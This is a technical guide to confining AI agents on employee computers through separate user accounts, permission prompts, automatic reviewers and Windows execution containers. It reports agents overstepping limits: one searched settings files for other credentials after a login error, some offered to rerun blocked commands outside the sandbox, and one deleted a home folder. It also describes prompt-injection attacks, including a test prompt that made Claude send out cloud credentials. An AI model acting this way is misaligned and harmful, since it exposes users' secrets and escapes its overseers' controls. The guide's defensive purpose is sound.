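# Sandboxing AI agents on employee devices

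## What a desktop agent can reach when it runs as the employee

A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's computer by running commands, changing files or operating applications. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are desktop agents made mainly for programmers; others sort documents or work through a web browser. Sandboxing an agent restricts it to part of the computer and some of what the company keeps on its network. Without such limits, an agent normally starts with all the access of the employee who launched it.

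### Identity, accounts and administrator rights

Operating systems grant a program access based on the account it runs under, a design much older than AI agents. When an employee signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, a record of the account's identity, groups and privileges. Every program that runs for that employee carries a copy, according to Microsoft's documentation. Each file has a list of the accounts and groups that may read, change or delete it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the program's token with the file's list and allows or refuses the attempt, a step Microsoft calls an access check. Any programs it starts inherit its token. macOS and Linux use a numbered user identity instead of a token, with much the same effect.

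That comparison does not take purpose into account. An employee may open a spreadsheet to correct it, and an agent may open the same spreadsheet and overwrite it by mistake, but the token and the list are identical in both cases, so the result is too. BeyondTrust's *Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents*, a guide from a company that sells software for restricting privileges, concedes that its product cannot tell an agent from its user as long as the agent stays within ordinary user rights. GitHub warns that once the user turns on automatic approval of everything, Copilot CLI can run any shell command that the user can. macOS is a partial exception because its privacy controls apply to individual applications, so a company can block an agent from the Documents folder even though the employee may open it.

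The two main types of account are administrator and standard. An administrator account can change the computer itself, for instance by installing drivers or altering system settings, while a standard account needs an administrator's password to do this. Windows narrows the difference. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that an administrator receives two tokens at sign-in, and that ordinary programs run with the weaker one until the administrator approves a request for the stronger. Companies can enforce the choice of account through device management (MDM) software, which sets and checks the configuration of their computers remotely.

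Giving employees standard accounts is worthwhile because it keeps an agent from reconfiguring the machine. It does very little to protect the employee's data, because the agent, like the employee, can open that data without administrator rights.

### One developer, ten resources

Consider a developer at a company of 300 people, who works on a laptop with the following things in reach.

| Resource | How a program running as the developer gets to it | What one failure could do |
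|---|---|---|
| Personal documents | Files in the home folder | Expose or erase tax forms and letters |
| Source repository | A working copy of the company's code, with permission to send changes back | Damage or leak the code |
| SSH key | A small file that logs in to servers in place of a password | Let a stranger into every server that accepts it |
| Staging key | Text in a settings file | Break the rehearsal copy of the company's product |
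| Production cloud key | Text in another settings file | Delete live systems or customer data |
| Password manager | An application that stays open after the developer unlocks it | Expose every stored password |
| Signed-in browser | Windows in which email and company sites already accept the developer | Send messages or change settings in the developer's name |
| Mapped finance share | A folder on a company server that looks like a local drive | Alter or leak invoices and payroll |
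| Synced company drive | A folder whose changes copy themselves to colleagues | Spread one deletion to everybody |
| VPN connection | A private route into the company's network | Open internal servers that outsiders cannot see |

If the developer asks an agent to fix a bug on the invoice page, the agent needs the repository and perhaps the staging key to test the fix. Least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the access its task requires, would limit the agent to those two. In the developer's own account it gets all ten, so the blast radius, the most damage one failure could do, is as large for a small bug fix as for a major migration.

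Official advice is firmly against letting an agent run as the employee. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote jointly, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, which makes it more important to limit what those agents can access.

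*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a working attack. Among those 207, 42% of the cases with a known location reached outside the project folder: 15% hit system files, 14% the user's own files and 13% secrets such as keys. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the command line reads a bare tilde as shorthand for that folder. People rarely post about uneventful sessions, so these figures show where damage occurs but not how often.

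### Three sources of harm and one boundary

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, sorts the dangers into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Any of the three could lead to harm through a developer's production cloud key.

Misuse includes carelessness. For example, a developer might tell the agent to delete some unused servers, forgetting that the active key belongs to the live system, and the agent would then delete servers that are in use.

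Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that no one requested. For example, an agent testing a bug fix might find that the staging key fails, then look through the settings files until it finds a key that works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log, in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. Better models may not solve the problem. They make fewer simple mistakes, but in Anthropic's experience they are also better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

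Outside attackers can use prompt injection, a method specific to AI systems. They place text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page or a project file, to make the agent follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to language models themselves, which predict the next piece of text from everything before it and have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Filters and training can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any fix will ever be complete and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. The general pattern is what security engineers call a "confused deputy", in which someone with little access gets a trusted program to use its greater access on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance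 adds that the logs then show a trusted identity doing permitted things.

An attacker can also reach the agent through the employee. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked the colleague to run it. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic observes that the model's defences had nothing to detect, because the request really did come from the user.

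If the agent cannot reach the production key, the careless order fails, the search through the settings files finds nothing that opens the live system, and the attacker's prompt cannot make the agent send the key. No one has to guess in advance which of the three will happen or judge whether an instruction is honest, which is the main advantage of a boundary over trying to recognise bad behaviour.

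A boundary cannot protect whatever the task needs inside it. The invoice-page agent needs the repository, so if it is misled, it can still damage the code or try to send it out. Limiting the second danger requires egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a program may send data to. Anthropic points out in its description of Claude Code's sandbox that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out an SSH key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access may be able to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

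### Why companies do not rely on approval prompts alone

As a simpler safeguard, many agents ask the user to approve risky steps. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Asking the user is appealing because the user knows what the task is.

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would approve too, so these rates don't prove carelessness. For a better test, Anthropic had an outside research firm show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

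The testers worked on an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces prompts. Developers protecting their own production systems might do better. But these caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, which fits what developers report about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

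Even a user who reads every prompt carefully may approve a harmful command, because the command may not reveal its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user approves an ordinary-looking build command, and a malicious component in the project reads the SSH key. Some attacks happen before the user is asked anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder.

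When people can set rules for an agent in advance, they tend to choose to decide case by case. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under those rules.

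Two technical measures reduce the number of permission prompts. The first is a process sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on one program and the programs it starts. In Claude Code's version, the agent can read files, can write only inside its working folder and has no network access by default. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84%. The agent still runs in the employee's account, and because it can still read files, the sandbox needs further rules to hide the developer's SSH key or personal documents. Zhong and colleagues also found that when a sandbox blocks legitimate work, several agents offer to run the command again without it, so a tired user has to decide again.

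The other measure is an automatic reviewer. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes riskier actions to a second AI model, which sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In the original tests, this reviewer missed about 17% of overeager actions, meaning steps that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so it has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but took an earlier remark by the user as consent.

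Newer results are stronger. In the August experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 13.6%. In a separate evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its then-current models with auto mode on, but the attackers had tuned their texts against an older model. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans in August 2026, and administrators can require it or turn it off. For most users it is probably better than clicking through prompts, especially since a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with all permission checks bypassed.

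The filter's 17% and newer 11% miss rates come from different kinds of test, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress, and at either rate more than ten of every hundred dangerous actions would get through. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The harm from a missed action depends on what the agent can reach, which depends largely on where it runs.

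In the employee's own account, the agent can reach all ten of the developer's resources except where a sandbox, a reviewer or a prompt stops it. In a second account, the agent has a different identity, so the operating system can block it from the developer's private files, but both accounts still share one computer. A virtual machine (VM) is a software computer that runs its own operating system on the physical one. Inside a VM, the agent's code can access only the folders that someone connects to the VM. Anthropic uses this approach in its Claude Cowork product. On another computer, the agent has no direct access to the developer's disk or open applications, and what it can reach depends on the accounts, keys and network connections that someone sets up there.

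## A second user account on the same computer

An agent profile is a user account that only the agent uses, with its own files and settings. The developer at the 300-person company keeps their everyday account, and the agent gets a second one on the same laptop. The agent's programs run as a different user, so the operating system blocks them from opening the developer's SSH key.

Giving the agent its own user account is quick and doesn't require a second operating system, and the agent can use ordinary Mac or Windows programs at full speed. Halfday's *Securing Your AI Agent on macOS with User Isolation* describes a team that ran OpenClaw, an always-on agent that takes orders through chat apps, on the Mac mini that held the team's SSH keys. The team created and locked down a separate account in about 20 minutes. But the boundary is weaker than a virtual machine's. JLarky, in *Running a Local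 Sandboxed macOS Desktop Using VNC and a Restricted User*, recommends a separate account to guard against accidental damage and says it is not meant to contain malicious software. Leanpub's *Running on macOS Using a Non Privileged Account* calls the same arrangement partial security.

### Building the agent profile

An administrator can build the profile by hand with the steps below. Windows can also create accounts for some agents automatically. Apple's *Intro to user account types* notes that a device management service can configure Mac accounts, which helps when there are more than a few laptops.

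| Step | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Create a local standard account | In System Settings, open Users & Groups, add a user and choose "Standard" | Run `New-LocalUser` as an administrator, add the account to the Users group, and sign in once so that Windows creates its profile folder |
| Keep it out of other groups | Leave it out of the administrators' group and any Docker group | Leave it out of Administrators, Remote Desktop Users and docker-users |
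| Sign in to nothing | Skip the Apple Account, email, company sites and the password manager | Skip the Microsoft account, OneDrive, email, company sites and the password manager |
| Start a new browser profile | Open the browser inside the new account and import nothing | The same |
| Bring in the work | Clone the one repository | The same |
| Create one handover folder | Put it inside `/Users/Shared` and admit only the two accounts | Put it outside both profiles and admit only the two accounts |
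| Switch off remote login | Turn off Remote Login and Screen Sharing | Turn off Remote Desktop |
| Switch off automatic elevation | Give the account no right to run commands as an administrator | Set User Account Control to deny elevation requests from standard accounts |

The agent's account should be local, meaning that it exists only on this laptop. The developer's everyday account probably belongs to the company's directory, whose groups control who can open the finance share, and an agent account in the same groups would get the same access. AskUI's *What the agent may do*, a checklist from a company whose agents test software by operating the screen, allows a directory account only if its groups cover nothing beyond the test machines, and rules out any account with access to production systems, file shares or mailboxes. On macOS, every new account, even a local one, joins a group called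 "staff", according to it-huset's *Phase 6 — Deployment*, a guide to installing OpenClaw. The developer is normally in that group too, so the agent can open any file that the developer has left open to it.

Cloning the repository is safer than copying the project folder. A Git clone copies only tracked files and their history. Developers usually leave settings files that contain keys untracked, so the clone won't include the staging key or the production cloud key. Copying the folder would include any key stored in it. A clone may still contain a key that someone once committed by mistake, so it's worth searching the history for secrets before giving the agent access.

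The agent doesn't need permission to send code to the company's server either. Code of Honor's *sandvault*, a free tool that sets up a second macOS account for coding agents, clones a repository into that account and lets the developer fetch the agent's changes. The developer can then review them and send them on from the everyday account. If the agent has to work with GitHub directly, it-huset recommends a token that covers only the chosen repositories and expires after, for instance, 90 days. If the invoice-page task also needs the staging key, somebody has to add one to the agent's account deliberately, preferably a separate key with fewer rights than the developer's own.

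The handover folder is for everything else that has to move between the accounts, such as a screenshot of the bug or a finished report. Mac permissions can partly control which way files move. Apple describes a "read only" setting, which suits files that the developer hands to the agent, and a "write only" setting, which turns a folder into a drop box where others can leave items but can't see what's inside. One handover folder with a subfolder of each kind is enough for most work.

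On a Mac, turning off remote login rules out JLarky's recipe for showing the agent's desktop in a window on the developer's own screen. The window is convenient, but it requires both Screen Sharing and Remote Login, which give anyone who obtains a password another way into the laptop. Fast user switching, which moves between two signed-in accounts from the menu bar, needs neither service but shows only one desktop at a time. A developer who still wants the window should at least restrict both services to the accounts that need them.

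A busy developer may type in an administrator's password when a program in the agent profile prompts for one. With administrator rights, the program can open every file on the laptop, including the ones the profile was supposed to keep away from it. If the profile blocks all such requests, an administrator has to install some tools in advance, which is a reasonable trade.

### What the operating system separates

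OpenAI engineer Wiesen notes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users cannot by default read one another's profile directories, which hold their documents, downloads and most program settings. This protection does not cover files outside the profile, so a developer who keeps code in a folder directly on the C: drive should check who can open it.

A Mac needs an extra command to keep one user out of another's home folder. *The macOS system must secure users' home folders*, a United States defence rule for macOS 26, explains that by default every valid user can enter the top level of every other user's home folder, and macOS closes only Apple's own folders inside it, such as Documents. Tenable's *5.1.1 Ensure Home Folders Are Secure* adds that other users can see into any new folder created there. Developers' home folders contain many of these, because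 programming tools often keep their settings at the top level. JLarky lists Amazon cloud credentials among the files that another account may be able to read, depending on how the tool that wrote them set the permissions.

A second account may not keep an agent out of the user's personal files. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes an OpenClaw agent running under a standard account on a dedicated Mac mini. OpenClaw's own security audit gave only a firewall warning, but when the author switched to the agent's account, it could list the personal home folder, including documents, downloads and OneDrive files. macOS normally closes the documents folder to other accounts. The author never established why it was open, but suspected the OneDrive configuration or a quirk of the set-up. The agent had had this access throughout installation and testing.

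The remedy in that case was to run `chmod 700` followed by the path of the home folder, so that the owner is the only ordinary user who can enter it. The defence rule also allows a looser setting, 711, which stops other users from listing the folder but lets them reach a file inside it if they know its location. Since credential files are kept in well-known places, 700 is the better choice for a laptop with an agent on it. The developer should run the command before installing the agent, then sign in to the agent profile and confirm that trying to open the developer's home folder produces a "Permission denied" error.

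A separate account gives the developer's stored passwords a second layer of protection. Apple's technical note *TN3137* explains that each Mac user has a login keychain, which is an encrypted file of passwords and certificates, and a newer "data protection" keychain, which macOS selects according to the user making the request. Eclectic Light Company's *An introduction to keychains and how they've changed* (2023) says the login keychain unlocks automatically when its owner signs in, because it has the same password as the account. It stays unlocked for the whole session, though macOS still checks whether it trusts the application requesting an item. An agent in the developer's account therefore runs while that keychain is unlocked. In a separate account, the agent has its own empty keychain, and the developer's keychain is a locked file in a folder the agent can't open. This is a good reason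 to give the new account a different password, since the developer's password also unlocks the developer's keychain. Both accounts share the System keychain, so personal passwords don't belong there.

Windows programs can get much the same protection from the Data Protection API. A program passes a secret to Windows, which encrypts it with a key derived from the user's sign-in credentials. Microsoft's *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)* says that typically only a user with the same credentials can decrypt the result, and usually only on the same computer. If the agent obtained a copy of the developer's encrypted passwords, it would still lack the key. However, a program can tie a secret to the machine instead of the user, and then any account on that laptop can decrypt it. A company should ask its software suppliers which method they use, particularly for VPN clients and backup tools that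 run for all users.

The two accounts also have separate login sessions, each with its own desktop, windows and clipboard. This matters most for agents that work by looking at the screen. AskUI warns that a run on an employee's working PC captures whatever is on the display, so an open Outlook or Teams window ends up in the saved evidence and in the request to the AI model. An agent signed in to its own session sees its own desktop instead. Starting a program under the second account from the developer's desktop isolates it less, because the files are separate but the screen may not be. OpenAI's *Windows*, the set-up guide for Codex, says that Codex's sandbox uses a private desktop by default for this reason.

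Granting an application Full Disk Access on a Mac can undo part of this separation. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* warns that such an application can reach all the files on the Mac, including data from other user accounts. Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) maintains that Full Disk Access can't override ordinary file permissions. If so, a closed home folder would still stop a program running as the agent, and Apple's warning would apply mainly to backup and security tools that run with system rights. It's safer to go by Apple's warning and grant Full Disk Access to nothing in the agent profile, especially not the terminal application, through which coding agents run their commands. macOS 27.3, which was in beta testing in November 2026, should help. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, reports that the default button becomes "Choose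 Folders" when a user adds an application, but existing permissions stay in force.

On Windows, Codex uses separate accounts but still lets the agent's commands read the developer's files. It creates two local users and runs the commands as one of them, which limits what the commands can change and whether they can use the network. OpenAI wanted the commands to be able to read whatever the developer can, so the set-up program gives both users read access to the developer's profile. Gadget Hacks, a technology site, reported that an early version opened access to all of `C:\Users` and broke SSH for some people. Codex's extra accounts therefore don't hide a production key stored in the developer's profile. To hide it, a company would have to put the whole agent in an agent profile or move the key.

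### What the two accounts still share

Both accounts use the same disk, and parts of it, such as the temporary folders, are open to every account. According to it-huset, external drives and network storage are also often readable by every account once somebody has connected them, and the list of running programs shows each command in full. If the developer types a password as part of a command, the agent may be able to read it. Effective remedies are to disconnect drives that the agent doesn't need, restrict access to the others, and keep secrets out of commands and temporary files.

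Shared program folders carry a different risk, because if the agent replaces a program that the developer later starts, the replacement runs with the developer's rights. it-huset warns that on a Mac the "staff" group can write to the folder of Homebrew, an installer for programming tools. Homebrew normally assigns that folder to the administrators' group instead, which would prevent a standard account from writing to it, but permissions change over the years, and the folder's settings show who has access. On Windows, Codex warns when it finds folders that everyone can write to, and OpenAI advises removing that permission where possible. Another solution is to give the agent profile its own copies of programming tools and keep the shared ones read-only.

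Local services, which are programs that listen for connections from the same computer, are easier to overlook. A developer's laptop often runs several, such as a test database, a preview of the website, and perhaps an MCP server, which gives an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol. The operating system normally lets any account connect to a local service, and the service then acts with the rights of the person who started it. Suppose the developer has opened a database tool with the production key. The agent can't read the key, but if the tool requires no password, the agent can use it to delete a table, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

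Some services are designed to work across the boundary between accounts. The sandvault tool runs a browser outside the agent's account and lets the agent operate it through a local connection. It provides similar access to Apple's iPhone simulator. The browser has none of the developer's cookies, so the exposure is small. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, is riskier. On Linux, permission to use it amounts to full control of the computer. It-huset advises treating the equivalent Windows group as privileged, yet its recommended set-up adds the agent's account to that group so that the agent can use containers. On a laptop with personal data, an agent that needs Docker is safer in a virtual machine. For other services, the developer can require a password or stop them while the agent works, then test the restriction by trying to connect from the agent's account.

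User accounts on the same computer usually share its network connection. If the developer has connected to the VPN, programs in the agent's account can generally reach the same internal servers. They still have to log in to servers that require it, but they can use any company wiki or test system that is open to everyone on the internal network. The simplest solution is to disconnect the VPN while the agent works, though few developers will want to do without it for a whole afternoon.

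A separate account also allows finer control of outgoing traffic. OpenAI's first Windows design ran commands as the developer and tried to block the network by pointing common tools at a dead address. Wiesen concedes that this was only advisory, because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. Windows Firewall couldn't block the agent's commands alone, because they ran under the same account as the developer's other programs. Once Codex had its own user accounts, a rule could block all outgoing traffic for one of them. The Codex program itself stays in the developer's account, so it can still contact the model. In a full agent profile, the rule has to let the agent reach its model provider and perhaps a source of software packages, and block other addresses. On a Mac, the ordinary firewall setting covers only incoming connections, so a company needs additional software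 for the same effect.

The handover folder and the returned code are open by design, and they are probably the most likely way for malicious code to reach the everyday account. If the agent has picked up a malicious component and the developer builds the project in the everyday account, that component runs as the developer and can read the SSH key that the separate account was meant to protect. The developer should read the changes first and run builds and tests inside the agent profile for as long as possible. Scripts and documents with macros need the same care. Emptying the folder after each task also limits what the agent can collect from it over time.

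The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation between the two accounts. Occasionally someone finds a flaw in a kernel or a system service that lets a program in one account gain the rights of another. AI models became much better at finding software flaws in 2026, so a company should allow for the possibility that an agent, or an attacker using one, could find such a flaw. Long (2026), in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, names kernel flaws as the biggest worry on a machine where agents install software freely, since a successful attacker could record keystrokes in the main account and steal the password manager's vault. Long moved all the agents into a virtual machine that November. Installing system updates promptly shortens the time in which an attacker can use a known flaw. Removing unneeded drivers and services leaves fewer places for flaws, but neither measure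 helps against a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

### The ten resources, before and after

The table assumes that the developer has closed the Mac home folder, cloned the repository and signed the agent profile in to nothing.

| Resource | In the developer's account | In the agent profile | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal documents | The agent can open and change them, subject to privacy prompts on a Mac | Out of reach | Account boundary |
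| Source repository | It can change the code and send it to the server | It can change its own clone | Still reachable, because the task needs it |
| SSH key | It can read the key | Out of reach | Account boundary |
| Staging key | It can read the key | It has a copy if someone supplies one | Still reachable if the task needs it |
| Production cloud key | It can read the key | Out of reach, unless the key is in the repository's history | Account boundary |
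| Password manager | It may get at the unlocked application | The developer's vault and open application are out of reach | Account boundary |
| Signed-in browser | It can act on email and company sites as the developer | It can load the login pages | Nobody signed in |
| Mapped finance share | It can open the files | It can find the server but has no login | Nobody signed in; on a Mac, check the connected drive too |
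| Synced company drive | It can delete files for everybody | The local copy is out of reach, and the online one asks for a login | Account boundary for the copy, nobody signed in for the service |
| VPN connection | It can reach internal servers | It can usually reach the same servers | Still reachable |

Macs are starting to protect slightly more data within a single account. In *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Tsai relays a user's finding that macOS 27 stops Terminal from opening Firefox's profile folder. The protection covers a hand-picked set of applications, so it doesn't replace a second account.

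Account boundaries hold until someone changes a permission or finds a flaw. Protections that depend on nobody having signed in are much more fragile, because they end when the developer enters a password in the agent's browser. Signing in takes a few seconds, needs no administrator, and gives the agent much the same access to email or the finance share as it had before it moved to a separate account.

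### Whether people will keep the accounts apart

The main practical objection to a second account is that the separation is fragile. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, accepts that user accounts are a security boundary but observes that "in practice everyone does all their work under a single user account". A second account is inconvenient, and the shortcuts people take can weaken the separation. When the agent needs a design document, a developer might copy over a whole folder because picking out one file takes longer. The developer might also sign in to the company's issue tracker from the agent's account with their usual password and forget to sign out. After a month, the agent's account may have access to half of what it was meant to be kept away from. Salerno and colleagues' survey, which found declining care over permissions, makes this plausible.

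The developer shouldn't have to assemble the profile. The company can set it up with the repository, the tools and the handover folder already in place, and with logins that belong to the agent. Alpert argues that in companies it makes more sense to give agents their own credentials, which need not carry all the permissions of the person who started them. If the agent has an issue-tracker login that can read one project, the developer has little reason to lend a personal one. Tools such as sandvault already start an agent in its own account with one short command, and Codex creates its Windows users during set-up, so few people need to know that the accounts exist.

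OpenAI's engineers controlled the whole set-up for Codex and still found that a properly separate user couldn't do enough, because simple attempts to read files failed. They responded by giving that user access to the developer's profile. A company's IT department will soon get the same complaints and be tempted to do the same. Existing security policy can also get in the way. According to OpenAI's guide, policies on some managed laptops block new local accounts, prevent changes to the firewall, or deny the new users the right to log on. Codex may then fall back to a weaker sandbox that runs under the developer's own identity. The IT department therefore has to permit the separate accounts before employees can use them.

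Provisioning works best when the company can specify in advance what the agent needs. Fixing the invoice page requires little more than one repository and one staging key, so a second account removes most of the danger for very little money. A second account is a much worse fit for an agent that sorts the developer's email and updates shared documents. That agent has to use the developer's own logins, and once somebody has signed it in, running it under a separate account does little to protect the mailbox.

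## Windows agent accounts and Microsoft Execution Containers

Setting up an agent profile by hand takes an administrator's time, and people have to keep the profile separate. Microsoft has begun to build the account and its limits into Windows. In October 2025 it announced agent accounts, which Windows creates once an administrator turns the feature on. It released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026 and the general version on 7 October. MXC is a toolkit that lets software developers declare in advance what an agent's code may access, and the operating system enforces those limits.

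### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through applications to update documents or send emails. Copilot Actions runs under its own standard account in an "agent workspace", a second Windows session with a separate desktop. Employees can keep working on their own desktop, watch the agent and take over when necessary.

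The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user of the device, so one administrator decides for everyone on a shared computer. The administrator requirement suits a company whose employees have standard accounts, because it leaves the decision to the IT department.

An agent in the workspace can ask for access to six folders in the employee's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. If it gets access, it can read and change the files there. Its access to the rest of the profile is limited, so it should not be able to reach the developer's SSH key, which is normally in a separate hidden folder. The tax forms are more exposed because many people keep such files in Documents. Access to Desktop also exposes any keys stored in a project folder there.

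Access to those six folders makes sense for an assistant that sorts files, but the invoice-page task needs only one repository and none of the developer's photographs. Microsoft also points out that users may have redirected the folders elsewhere. If Documents is part of a synced company drive, an agent that deletes a file there may delete it for colleagues too.

At first, users could block agents' access to the six folders only by turning the whole feature off. By December 2025, preview versions of Windows had a settings page for each agent where users could always allow access to all six folders, be asked every time, or never allow it. Windows asks by default, which is better than silent access but relies on people reading each request. It is safer to choose "never" and share one folder with the agent's account for exchanging files. Microsoft says users can share files with an agent account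 as they would with a relative or coworker who uses the same computer.

The agent's account can also open any folder open to all signed-in users and run any application an administrator has installed for everyone. A company can limit which applications the agent can run by installing them only for the people who need them. MCP servers that developers register with Windows run inside the workspace by default, which keeps a badly written one from getting the employee's full access.

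Microsoft warned when it released the feature that AI models can make mistakes and produce unexpected results, and that prompt injection hidden in a document or an on-screen element could lead an agent to send out data or install malware. The separate account does little against an attack that stays within the shared folders. For example, the developer might download an invoice containing hidden instructions to upload everything in Documents. An agent with access to the six folders and the internet can read the invoice and carry out the instructions without crossing the account boundary.

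The new account makes it easier to find out afterwards who did what, because Windows attributes the agent's actions to that account. The records still can't show whether the agent was acting for the developer or an attacker. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to carry a trusted signature, so it can block any that turn out to be malicious.

Because the agent is a second signed-in user, the preview had some side effects. Windows would not go to sleep during an active Copilot conversation, and an employee shutting down the computer might see a warning that somebody else was still using it. Some companies that used Microsoft's Endpoint Privilege Management found leftover agent profiles in the users' folder. These faults are minor, but an IT department should know about them before employees start reporting an unknown user on their laptops.

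### How MXC confines a program

The agent workspace was first used with Microsoft's own agent. MXC is for any agent developer, and it limits the agent to a list of permitted resources instead of a fixed set of folders. Suppose the maker of a coding agent wants to let it run tests on the invoice page.

1. The agent's software prepares a request in JSON, a structured text format. The request contains the command and a policy, which lists the folders the command may read, the folders it may change and the network destinations it may contact. The policy can also cover the clipboard and the display. For the invoice page, the test command needs to read the programming tools and change the cloned repository, and it may not need the network at all.
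2. MXC checks the request and selects a container. On Windows 11 the default is a process container, which confines one program and whatever that program starts. A developer can choose a stronger type.
3. MXC translates the policy into the operating system's own controls, and Windows starts the command under them.
4. Windows refuses any attempt to go beyond the policy. The agent's software receives the command's output and a code showing whether it succeeded.

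CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives programmers a small working example in which a command can read its working folder, can't open outgoing connections, and has 30 seconds to finish. For an agent that has to edit code, the article recommends giving write access only to a disposable copy of the project.

Process containers let Windows distinguish an agent from its user, which the ordinary access check can't do. *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists AppContainer among the Windows mechanisms that MXC uses. An AppContainer adds a second identity to the program's token, and Windows opens a file only if the file's access list allows both the user and the container. The access list on the developer's SSH key allows the developer but not the container, so the agent's command can't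 read the key even though it runs in the developer's account.

The agent also can't rewrite the policy, so generated code can't give itself access to another folder. In the release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" and keeps the policy outside the contained program's control.

The protection depends on which parts of the agent run inside the container. A developer can confine only the code that the model generates, that code plus plugins and tools, or the entire agent. For coding agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running the agent in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers. The agent's main program then has the user's full access, and the container policy doesn't apply to files it reads directly rather than through a contained command.

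An employee may also let a blocked command run outside the container, a weakness Zhong and colleagues found in several agents' sandboxes. A supplier's claim that an agent "supports MXC" is too vague, so a company evaluating the agent should ask which operations run inside the container and whether an employee can approve running an operation outside it.

Someone still has to write the policy, and it's hard to predict every file that a build or test will need. Antipov describes three MXC modes that help with this. Enforcement mode blocks forbidden actions. Learning mode also blocks them but records each attempt in a report, while permissive mode records them and lets them go ahead. A developer can run a typical task in permissive mode and write a policy based on what the task used.

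Permissive mode doesn't enforce the policy, so it is suitable only for trusted code. CodeReport Global relays a similar warning from the MXC project about the command-line tool's audit option, which turns off the sandbox's protection. Permissive mode is safest to try on a test computer with a sample project and no real keys. The developer also has to judge each entry in the report, because the agent may have used something it shouldn't have. If the agent searched for other credentials during a permissive run, as in the incident from Anthropic's log, copying the report straight into the policy would allow it to do so again.

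### Processes, sessions and micro-VMs

MXC can apply the same kind of policy to containers of different strength. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes three main levels and suggests what work to run at each.

| | Process isolation | Session isolation | Micro-VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it separates | A program from files and network addresses outside its policy | The agent's programs from the employee's account, desktop, clipboard and input devices | The agent's code from the main Windows system |
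| What remains shared | The employee's login session and the Windows kernel | The Windows kernel | The physical computer |
| Cost | Low, with little delay for each command | A second account and session to run and manage | A small operating system image for each machine, but less overhead than a full VM |
| Suitable work | Coding, with many short commands | Long tasks, or automation that needs a desktop | Sensitive data or untrusted code from outside |

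The practical case for process isolation is speed. A coding agent may change a line and rerun a test dozens of times in an hour, and even a short delay on each run might irritate developers enough that they turn the protection off. Microsoft calls process isolation fast and lightweight but gives no timings, so a company with large builds should measure the delay on its own code.

Session isolation is similar to the agent profile described in the last section, except that Windows creates the account and the session. The account can be local or come from Entra, Microsoft's service for company logins. A separate session protects files and also prevents some attacks that depend on a shared desktop, where a malicious program might show the employee a fake password window or send keystrokes to another application. The program can't easily do either from its own session.

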